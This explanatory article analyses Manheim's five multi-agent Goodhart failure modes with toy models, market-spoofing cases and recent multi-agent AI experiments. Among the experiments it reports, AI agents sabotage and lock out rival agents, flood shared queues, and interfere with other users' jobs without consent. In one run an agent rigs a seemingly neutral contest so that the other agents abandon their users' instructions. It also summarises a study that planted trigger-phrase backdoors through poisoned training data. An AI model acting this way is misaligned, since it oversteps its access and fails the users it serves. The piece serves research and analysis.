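# Manheim's Multiparty Goodhart Failure Modes for Interacting AI Systems

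## What did Manheim add to Goodhart's law, and why should several agents make it worse?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control outcomes. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, warning that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI safety researchers adopted it because training a machine learning system consists largely of optimizing a measure, and that measure is rarely what the designers care about.

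Most of that research considers one optimiser at a time. In 2019 the policy researcher David Manheim published a paper on what happens when several systems optimise at once in a shared environment. He sorted the resulting failures into five modes, sketched toy models of them, and argued that such failures are in some sense unavoidable. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

### One optimiser, four ways to fail

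Manheim and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had worked out the vocabulary a year earlier in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The paper distinguishes an optimiser's true goal (G), which it usually cannot measure directly, from the metric (M) it optimises instead. Overoptimisation means pushing the metric so far that further gains no longer help the goal, or harm it. A Goodhart effect is the collapse of the statistical relation between goal and metric under optimisation. In the basic set-up, the optimiser fixes a threshold and accepts only those states of the world in which the metric exceeds it.

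They describe four variants, which Garrabrant illustrated with basketball in *New paper*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. In the regressional variant, the metric contains noise, so selecting on the metric also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to a shorter star. In the extremal variant, extreme values of the metric tend to occur in unusual conditions, where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone intervenes on a metric that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals, such as an aspiring professional player who lies about his height.

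The regressional case has the simplest model:

M = G + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no metric is exact, but it need not be ruinous. Suppose the metric is the goal plus independent noise, and both the goal and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected goal value is then 2 for a state that scores 4 on the metric, and 3 for a state that scores 6. The score is twice the expected goal value, but a higher score still brings more of what the optimiser wants on average.

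### When a flawed metric does harm

Whether optimisation ends in harm or mere disappointment depends heavily on the tail of the error, meaning how often the gap between metric and goal is very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) started from the same model, with the error independent of the goal, and asked what happens as a selector keeps an ever smaller top fraction of scores. If goal and error are both normal, the correlation between metric and goal within that fraction falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal rises and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless, a result they call weak Goodhart. A power-law error, whose extreme values are far more common, produces strong Goodhart, in which the correlation turns negative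 and the goal rises, then falls back towards its average without selection.

A metric can correlate highly with the goal and still be unsafe for selecting the very best options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors implies that a metric with a correlation of 0.99 is safe for selecting roughly the top 14 per cent of options, but not a smaller share. Under the same rule, selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

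Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a matching result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a learned imitation of human ratings. If the error in those scores is light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimisation can raise utility without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the starting model, even under the usual penalty for moving far from it. With heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high utility. They also sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

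The reassuring cases in both papers assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. When the goal and the error were both normally distributed, the Goodhart effect stayed mild, provided that the goal varied more than the error. They then constructed a heavy-tailed error that is large where the goal is small. Selecting on the metric now drove the goal to its minimum of zero, and did so faster when the error's tail was lighter. The outcome therefore depends on where the large errors occur as well as on how heavy the tail is.

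Researchers disagree about how reassuring the mild cases are. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and that the harmful regime is plausibly the default. The theorems do not establish this, because they leave open what kind of error real systems have, and measurements by Kwa and colleagues point the other way, at least for two small reward models. The outcome also depends on the strength and method of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable optimiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. It also shows that a sufficiently constrained optimiser still improves on the status quo. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n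 selection, where a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the top score, avoids the severe form of the failure for a certain class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### From one optimiser to several

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy includes other agents only in the adversarial variant, mostly where a regulator chooses a metric and an agent that knows the metric games it. The energy company Enron, for example, knew how the Californian electricity market's optimiser worked and traded to exploit it. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring". In many settings no one acts as the regulator. Trading programs, for example, trade against one another, and each has a metric that the others can only guess at.

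Manheim took this up in 2018 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, which asked readers for feedback. Manheim wrote that the older treatment focused "far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". The post contains the first list of the five modes. Manheim meant the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps, but was not sure it was either.

A preprint followed that October, and the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* published the paper in 2019. Manheim describes the failures as already occurring, "largely unnoticed", and judges those seen so far to be minimally disruptive. The examples come from both human institutions and automated systems, with finance prominent among them. Manheim also changed the boundaries of some categories between drafts. An attacker who finds exploitable quirks in a victim's goal function is an example of goal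 co-option in the forum post but of adversarial misalignment in the published paper.

A multi-agent optimisation failure, by Manheim's definition, occurs when an agent that can achieve good outcomes in some scenarios acts against its own interest because of what other agents do. The condition about good outcomes keeps out systems that never worked in the first place. The five modes are these:

- In accidental steering, several agents together move a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, and where its metric fails.
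- In coordination failure, agents clash although their goals could be compatible.
- In adversarial misalignment, which the body of the published paper also calls adversarial optimization, an opponent uses its model of a victim to pick situations where the victim's own model fails.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent feeds a victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it.
- In goal co-option, an opponent controls the system that a victim runs on or relies on, and so changes what the victim does.

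### The poker argument

Manheim uses Texas Hold'em poker to show why extra agents make a problem harder in kind as well as in size. Each player holds two private cards, and all players share five cards on the table. Without betting, a player only has to estimate the chance of holding the best hand. The number of possible situations with P players is

52! / ((47 − 2P)! × 5! × 2^P),

which comes to about 2.8 × 10¹² for two players. Manheim gives 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for three. That is somewhat too high, because the printed formula has 2P in the divisor where it should have 2^P, one factor of two for the order of each player's private cards. The two expressions coincide for two players and part ways at three, where the correct count is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The slip leaves the point intact: a third player still multiplies the number of situations by 903, the number of ways to deal two cards from the 43 that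 remain.

A bet carries information about hidden cards, so each player has to revise an estimate of everyone else's hand after every bet. The others know this and may try to deceive him by bluffing with a weak hand, or by betting low on a strong one to lure more money into the pot. A good player therefore needs a model of the cards, a model of the other players, and a model of what those players believe about him. Manheim cites a calculation by Billings and colleagues showing that a simplified two-player game with at most three rounds of betting per stage is about as large as a four-player game without betting, so betting adds roughly as much complexity as two more players.

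These counts show that the full problem is enormous, but not that players fail at it. Researchers had essentially solved one two-player form of poker by 2015, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables without anything close to a complete model of the game. Poker also has fixed rules and an unambiguous score, so a metric is unlikely to diverge much from the goal. The example supports the narrower claim that modelling other agents who are modelling you is very demanding, and Manheim grants that the general problem is much broader than a rigidly structured game can show.

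### Are such failures unavoidable?

Manheim argues that any intelligence has to simplify, since even the game of Go has more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe. A machine learning system builds its model from the data it has seen, and the model is least reliable far from those data. The more an agent optimises a system, the more the system changes and the further it moves from those data. The model also has to cover other agents, because they are part of the system, but designers often treat their behaviour as noise or assume that no adversary exists. Those agents also act on their own simplified models.

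Manheim argues that simplified models lead to imperfect control, using a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Manheim takes its contrapositive to be that any attempt to control a system more complex than the model will be imperfect.

The theorem does not support Manheim's claim. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if, together with the system, it produces outcomes that vary as little as possible (that is, have minimal entropy). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state of the system. But several states may share an action. Suppose a system has four states, and action A gives the right outcome in states 1 and 3, and action B in states 2 and 4. A regulator that tracks only whether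 the state's number is odd or even controls this system perfectly, with a model that has half as many states. The theorem's actual contrapositive is the much weaker claim that a regulator is not the simplest optimal one if it sometimes takes different actions in the same state. It may still be optimal, since Conant and Ashby allowed for equally successful regulators that do not model the system, which they called unnecessarily complex.

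Recent work makes the theorem even less useful here. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that Conant and Ashby did not strictly prove what their title claims. Under their replacement theorem, an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but those beliefs may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the original theorem's premises hardly ever hold in the real world.

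Manheim's argument can largely do without the theorem, because practical models leave things out whether or not it applies. The step from an imperfect model to a serious failure is weaker. If errors are independent and light-tailed, an agent can optimise an imperfect metric hard and still get a better result, so the certainty of some error does not imply serious harm. Manheim's abstract calls the failures unavoidable only "in some senses", which is defensible, but the discussion at the end of the preprint treats their continued occurrence as beyond question, which the argument from simplification does not establish.

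Formal work since Manheim's paper suggests a better reason to expect trouble from several agents. It finds mild effects mostly when the metric's errors are independent of the goal. An opponent who studies a victim and picks the situations where the victim's metric is most wrong can produce large errors just where the goal fares badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the possibility that an attacker could inject data to make extreme errors more likely, and they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings can do the same without an attacker. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far a user's tastes drift towards what it has already shown. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, metric and goal correlated at 0.8, but the candidate with the best metric scored 986 on the goal, while the highest-scoring candidate reached 56,539. The simulation involved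 only one algorithm and one user. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial players to future work, so the step from these results to Manheim's five modes remains an inference, though a more promising one than the step from Conant and Ashby.

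## How can agents that mean no harm push one another into failure?

Two of Manheim's five modes, accidental steering and coordination failure, can occur without an opponent. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) gives two toy models of each. The models contain only algebra, so the numbers used to work through them are illustrations, not Manheim's own.

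### Steering by accident

In Model 1.1, the metric equals the goal up to a point a. Beyond a, further gains on the metric harm the goal:

M = G, where M ≤ a

M = a − G, where M > a

The agents can push the metric past the threshold a only by acting together. Suppose a is 10 and each agent can add 4. Two agents bring the metric to 8, and the goal is also 8. A third brings the metric to 12, and the goal falls to 10 − 12 = −2.

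An agent that learned about this system by acting alone would never have seen the metric exceed 4, and in that range the metric and the goal agree perfectly. No amount of solo testing would therefore reveal the failure. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, except that the agent could not have reached the extreme by itself.

A small overshoot is disastrous here only because the formula has a sudden drop. The goal is 10 when the metric is exactly 10, but roughly 0 just past that point, and it declines from there. If the goal instead fell from 10 by one point for each extra point on the metric, three agents would still overshoot, but the goal would end up at 8, no worse than with two. A fourth agent would bring it down to 4.

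Model 1.2 hides the danger better. Each agent's metric is its own contribution x, while the goal depends on everyone's contributions and flips when their sum passes a threshold T:

G = a + sum of all x, where the sum ≤ T

G = a − sum of all x, where the sum > T

In Model 1.2, a is only a baseline. With a baseline of 0, a threshold of 12 and contributions of 3, four agents produce a result of +12. A fifth agent pushes the total past the threshold, and the result becomes −15. Each agent's own metric is 3 in both cases, so it carries no information about the other agents. In Model 1.1, an agent that knew the danger point could watch its metric and stop in time.

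Five agents that know the threshold and how many of them there are can each stop at 2.4 and reach +12 without seeing one another's variables. Manheim writes that these agents have "no obvious way" to stay below the threshold because they cannot see those variables, but the failure happens only if they also don't know the limit or how many others are pushing towards it. That ignorance is realistic since, as Manheim remarks, people often discover such limits only when something breaks.

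Manheim's first example is overfishing. Each group sees only the fish in its own region, and once the total catch passes a threshold, the population collapses and recovers very slowly. This fits Model 1.2 as long as nobody knows where the threshold is. But Manheim calls the example a "coordination failure" even though he lists it under accidental steering, and he adds that real fishing groups are usually selfish, which makes the dynamics more extreme. Selfish fleets may foresee the collapse and keep fishing because others would catch any fish they left, so the collapse would not result from a failure to anticipate it. A survey of the fish stock might be enough for fleets that don't know the threshold, but selfish fleets need an enforced quota.

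### The $23 million book

Manheim gives a pricing spiral on Amazon as an automated example. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen (2011) described how a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and their prices were rising.

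Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. UPI (2011) reported the same two multipliers. Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price stays put: if the rival charges $100, profnath charges $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. When the two rules react to each other, each daily round multiplies the price by

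0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Because the product is greater than 1, the price grows by about 27 per cent a day and doubles roughly every three days. Eight rounds take the price from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded early on to within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak. If bordeebook's multiplier had been below about 1.0017, the product would have been less than 1 and both prices would have fallen.

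Both rules probably had a sensible purpose. Profnath seems to have wanted the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged enough to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. The day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and then bordeebook's fell to $134.97, presumably because a person had noticed. With the same multipliers and no further intervention, the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days.

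The case is a good example of accidental steering, since neither rule accounted for the other and neither could have produced the spiral alone. Manheim cites it alongside Model 1.2, but it fits that model less well because the spiral involved no threshold and prices grew at the same rate throughout. The damage was also slight, probably no more than a lost sale or two.

Manheim's other example is academic research. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that poor methods spread because careers depend on publication, with "no deliberate cheating nor loafing" required. They also found that statistical power in the behavioural sciences, which is a study's chance of detecting a real effect, had not improved over 60 years. Researchers are judged by a metric, publication count, though the goal is discovery. But a researcher who publishes a lot of weak work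 may do very well, while science as a whole suffers. Under Manheim's definition an agent has to damage its own interest, so the example counts only if the researchers wanted true findings.

### Bidding against an ally

Model 2.1 moves on to coordination failure. Agents bid for a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid:

share of agent i = bid of agent i ÷ sum of all bids

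Agents that bid for a resource can use it only with the money they have left. Suppose two agents have 10 each and bid the same amount. Each gets half of the resource whether they both bid 1 or both bid 5, but they have 18 left between them in the first case and only 10 in the second. Manheim compares this to science funding, where the effort that goes into winning grants is no longer available for research. The result can be a net loss even if every field of research benefits everyone.

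Manheim leaves the agents' utility function open, so the model does not determine how much they will bid. To see why bids might rise, let each agent care only about its own holdings, and value the whole resource at 20 and each unit of unspent money at 1. If both bid 1, each ends up with 10 from its half of the resource and 9 in unspent money, or 19 in total. An agent that raises its bid to 3 gets three quarters of the resource and ends up with 15 + 7 = 22. Its rival has the same incentive to bid more, and the bids settle only when both reach 5. Each agent then has 10 + 5 = 15, less than the 19 it had when both bid 1.

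Those agents are selfish. Manheim makes a stronger claim in Model 2.2, that agents with identical reward functions still overspend when they don't coordinate. Whether they do depends on what they know. If two equally capable agents want the same total, and both know this, neither cares which of them holds the resource. When both bid 1, an agent that raises its bid to 2 cuts the money left over from 18 to 17 and gains nothing, so minimal bidding is stable even if the agents never talk to each other.

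The waste returns if each agent mistakenly believes that the other will squander whatever it gets. Each then considers only its own share and its own money, as a selfish agent would, so both bid 5. Having identical goals doesn't prevent this if the agents don't know their goals are identical. Manheim similarly remarks that coordination is especially difficult when agents know too little about one another's goals. Model 2.2 should have included that ignorance as a condition.

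Manheim points out that a less capable agent can also harm its own goal by winning a resource that it then uses badly. Citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, he adds that agents can coordinate only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable way to resolve it.

### Crowded queues and identical choices

When Manheim wrote, there were few autonomous agents to observe outside finance and games, but there are many more now. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes several experiments in which Anthropic's Claude models had to share an environment.

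In one, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs to resubmit requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This resembles Model 2.1, with the rate of requests as the bid. If every agent asks 30 times a second, none gets a larger share than if each had asked once a minute. Anthropic gives the count for a single run and does not report how many jobs would have been completed with fewer requests, so the figure measures wasted requests but not the effect on the agents' actual work.

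Anthropic attributes part of the trouble to similarity between agents. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice even when they have countless options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents converged on one strategy and all betrayed one another at once.

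Similarity between agents makes accidental steering more likely, though it is not one of Manheim's modes. Suppose each of the five agents in Model 1.2 contributes 3 with a probability of one half, and otherwise nothing. They pass the threshold only if all five contribute. If they choose independently, this happens 1 time in 32, and the goal averages about +6.6. If they are copies that always choose alike, it happens half the time, and the goal averages −7.5. Each agent, viewed alone, behaves the same way in both cases. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models, but still to vary less than people would.

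Another experiment comes closer to Model 2.2 because the agents had a common task. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together over 12 hours. In swarms of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. A common goal was not enough to make the older models coordinate. However, they wasted finished work rather than bids for a resource, so the experiment supports Manheim's category better than it supports the model.

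### Separate agents for separate users

Coordination failure in Manheim's sense can also arise between agents whose goals differ but could be compatible. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in roughly that situation. Each agent served its own user, and the users' requests competed for something scarce, but useful compromises were available. The paper compared these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users at once.

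In one environment, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI usage that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four agents competed to get corrected code into a shared project before a deadline. In a third, agents for patients had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic and rebook the people they displaced. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The last row covers cases where the relevant facts arrived over several calls, and shows the percentage in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

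| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared usage budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

Without messages, the teams sharing the usage budget managed only 7 and 2 per cent. In a fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

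Some of these losses come from the kind of ignorance that Model 2.2 depends on. Teams facing the code deadline rarely merged the most valuable changes first. When Paliskara and colleagues told every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority, the team reached about 97 per cent, above the coordinator. Among the personal assistants, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the request in view in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases when it placed the order. It honoured the request far less often when the request was not in view.

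Missing information doesn't explain every failure, though. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they could not send messages, but only 69.5 per cent when they could. For 57 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed when the facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action and still didn't book a timely appointment.

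The agents also did not overbid as Model 2.1 would suggest. As teams sharing the usage budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, but episodes with this interference usually scored higher than those without it. Paliskara and colleagues also measured the result for the group, while Manheim's definition requires an agent to damage its own interest. When a budget cannot cover every job, a better plan for the group may still leave some users with less.

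### Three agents, one backend

Anthropic's most dramatic experiment is also the hardest to classify. The company told each of three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server, in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

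All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for instance by shutting rivals out of the system or disguising their own programs. Episodes ended when one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed on a truce, or time ran out with the conflict unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

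The 98 per cent figure describes how the episodes ended and gives little information about how the agents behaved before then. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action faster.

The experiment is a poor example of coordination failure because the instructions were incompatible from the start. One backend cannot be moved wholesale into three languages. One could object that an instruction is only a metric, and that the three users' goals would have been compatible if they all wanted a working service. That is possible, but Anthropic mentions no such wider goal in its description. The agents' ignorance of one another's orders explains the escalation better than it explains the conflict itself.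 They mistook conflicting orders for hostility, and truces often followed once they recognised the mistake, though the orders remained incompatible.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions. The truce ended the sabotage, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

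## How can one agent turn another's metric, data or machinery against it?

In Manheim's other three modes, an opponent (O) exploits a victim (V) through the situation V faces, the evidence V learns from or the machinery V relies on. Manheim gives full equations for adversarial misalignment but describes spoofing, filtering and goal co-option mostly in words. The numbers illustrating the models below are again not Manheim's.

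### Leaving the victim with bad options

In Model 3.1 the two agents want opposite things. Some quantity x is good for V and bad for O:

G_V = x

G_O = −x

V cannot see x, so it uses a metric X, which equals x plus random noise, and picks the option with the highest X. The variance of the noise depends on another quantity, y. O sees both X and y and acts first, leaving V with options whose X is low and noisy. O cannot see x either, but it only needs to know where X is unreliable.

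The noise alone makes V's choices worse, through ordinary regressional error that has been deliberately increased. Suppose V chooses among 100 options whose values of x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If V could see x, its pick would have an x of about 2.51 on average. When V relies on its noisy readings, that average falls to 1.77 if the noise has a variance of 1, and to 0.79 if the variance is 9.

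O can hurt V by spoiling only some of the readings. If half the options have a noise variance of 1 and the other half 9, the highest reading comes from the noisier half more than 99 per cent of the time, and V's pick averages about 0.7. V would have got 1.59 by ignoring the noisier half. It loses because it treats all readings alike. If it knew y, it could discount the noisier ones. That fits Manheim's definition of the mode, in which the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system.

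V does better than choosing at random, however large the noise. O can do more harm by removing good options. If O removes the 50 options with the highest readings, V's pick averages about 0, the same as a random choice from the original 100.

One of Manheim's examples is a game engine that learns which openings its rival plays worst. Another is an attacker who reconstructs a private model by sending it queries, then uses the copy to work out how to evade or attack the original. Manheim expects simple agents to be exploited by agents that model them accurately, and slow agents to be more vulnerable than fast ones.

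### A metric that works only because of the victim

Model 3.2 is subtler:

M_V = G_V + X

M_O = G_O × X

Here X is something that V's metric, M_V, rewards but V does not care about. After seeing M_V, O chooses a metric that picks out states of the world where the product of X and O's goal, G_O, is high. The product is high when both factors are strongly positive, which is good for O, but also when both are strongly negative, which is bad for O. O's metric is therefore no guide to its goal by itself. But V then selects states with a high M_V, which usually have a high X. This removes most of the states where both factors are negative, so most of those left are good for O.

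Suppose G_V, G_O and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between O's goal and O's metric is 0 over all states, but about 0.87 among states where M_V is at least 2. If O discards the states where its metric is negative, O's goal still averages 0 over the remaining states. If V then keeps only those where M_V is at least 2, O's goal averages about 0.74.

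The zero correlation depends on X having a mean of 0. Manheim allows X any mean and doesn't state this condition. Manheim and Garrabrant didn't state it either in the 2018 model that this one adapts. If X had a mean of 1, the correlation would be about 0.71 before V selected anything, and O's metric would be useful without V's help.

Manheim writes that even weak selection by O is enough to hijack V's choice. In this example, however, the hijacking doesn't hurt V, whose goal averages 1.32 in the states it selects whether or not O has first discarded those where O's metric is negative. V loses only when O selects harder. If O keeps only states where its metric is at least 1, V's average falls to about 1.0, because those states tend to have extreme values of X and more of V's score comes from the quirk. With weak selection, then, Model 3.2 describes free-riding rather than a failure in Manheim's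 sense.

### False evidence and hidden evidence

In Model 4.1, V learns from public data about the world, and O adds made-up events to those data. In Model 4.2, V chooses which data to collect, so O builds sources that look informative. For example, O might set up decoys (honeypots) or pose as many separate parties (a Sybil attack). In Model 4.3, O only hides true evidence, which Manheim points out can work even where false data are impossible to produce.

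Online reviews show how effective hiding data can be. Suppose 100 customers would review a shop honestly, 60 with five stars and 40 with one, for an average of 3.4. The shop would need 220 fake five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.5. It could get the same result by discouraging 32 of the 40 unhappy customers from posting. Every posted review would then be genuine, so checking them one by one would not reveal the manipulation.

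Manheim also returns to the Amazon pricing spiral. Readers of Eisen's post had suggested that buyers could use fake quotes to get discounts from sellers whose programs set prices based on other quotes. If a program charges 0.9983 times the lowest quote, a fake quote of $10 would make it charge $9.98. Manheim lists this under Model 4.2, but it fits Model 4.1 better because such a program uses whatever quotes are available rather than searching for informative ones.

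### Three ways to mislead a market

Manheim's financial examples help distinguish the modes, because one trader could use three different methods on the same victim. The trader could buy heavily, wait for other programs to take the rising price for a trend and join in, and then sell to them. The trades and the price rise are real, but the victims misread the cause. Manheim counts this as adversarial misalignment. The trader could instead spoof the market by posting large orders and cancelling them before anyone fills them. Or the trader could filter the evidence available to other traders by using a dark pool, a private venue where they don't see the orders.

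The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, documented the second method in a July 2013 order, *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia*. In one example, Coscia's program offered to sell 17 crude oil contracts at $85.29 a barrel, slightly below everyone else. Within a fraction of a second, it also entered much larger orders to buy at $85.26, $85.27 and $85.28. These made it look as if the price was about to rise, so other traders were more likely to buy the 17 contracts. After the contracts sold, the program cancelled its large orders and repeated the trick in reverse, with a small order to buy and large orders to sell.

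On some days the program did this hundreds of times in a single type of contract, and it made about $1.4 million in ten weeks. Coscia and the company settled without admitting or denying the findings. They had to give up the profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for a year. The CFTC (2013) described the case as the first under the spoofing ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law.

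Spoofing cases still come up. A note from the law firm Orrick, *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), describes a settlement over about 50 alleged instances in 2019. The trader allegedly placed the false orders mainly in one Treasury bond future while holding real positions in related futures and bonds, so false evidence in one market misled people trading in another.

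Coscia's large bids were the best prices on offer, and anyone quick enough could have accepted them. They were false evidence only because he intended to cancel them, and the law defines spoofing by that intention. A victim sees the orders but not the intention, so it often can't tell which of Manheim's modes it is facing.

The example also stretches Manheim's category, which he defines as false or filtered evidence in a victim's training data. Coscia's orders were very brief and probably taught other traders nothing, but they misled traders whose methods were already fixed. The category therefore has to cover both false training data and false inputs to a fixed method, and researchers have since tested AI systems against both.

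### One liar among four sources

Anthropic tested whether its Claude models notice false inputs. In each episode, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information about the world came from four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Anthropic never told the model that a source might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

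Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the lying scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models closed more of the gap between the first policy's performance and the second's. In the routing task, accuracy fell as the scout lied more often, but Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent while Sonnet models dropped as low as 62 per cent.

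By Manheim's standards, the scripted liar was a weak opponent because it had no model of its victim. A cleverer liar could limit its lies to things that no other scout reported. It could also control several scouts and have them tell the same lie, which would make an honest scout look like the liar. The scores therefore probably overstate how well these models would do against an opponent that adapts.

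Making the models more suspicious would also have a drawback, because an agent that discounts every lone dissenter protects itself against one liar but loses true evidence that only one agent holds. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These failures closely resemble the effect of filtering, except that no opponent hid anything.

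### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for false lessons in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

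The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. In the review example, by contrast, the number of fakes needed grows with the number of honest reviews. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the false lesson. Training on more clean text is therefore a poor defence, at least up to the model sizes that Souly and colleagues tested.

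### Taking over the machinery

One small example illustrates Models 5.1 to 5.3, for which Manheim gives no equations. Suppose V must choose between A, worth 5 to its owner, and B, worth 3. O wants V to choose B.

- In Model 5.1, O changes V's reward function so that B scores higher.
- In Model 5.2, V chooses A, but O intercepts the output and replaces it with B.
- In Model 5.3, O alters the stored labels or input data, for instance by swapping the two values.

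The outcome is B in all three models, but in Model 5.2 V's record shows A, so the owner can discover the switch by comparing the record with what happened. In the other two, V's record matches its action. Manheim warns that a slight change to a reward function may have no obvious effect until after deployment, and that altering inputs during training may leave fewer traces than planting false data. An opponent that can only observe V's system still learns things about V that it can exploit through the other modes.

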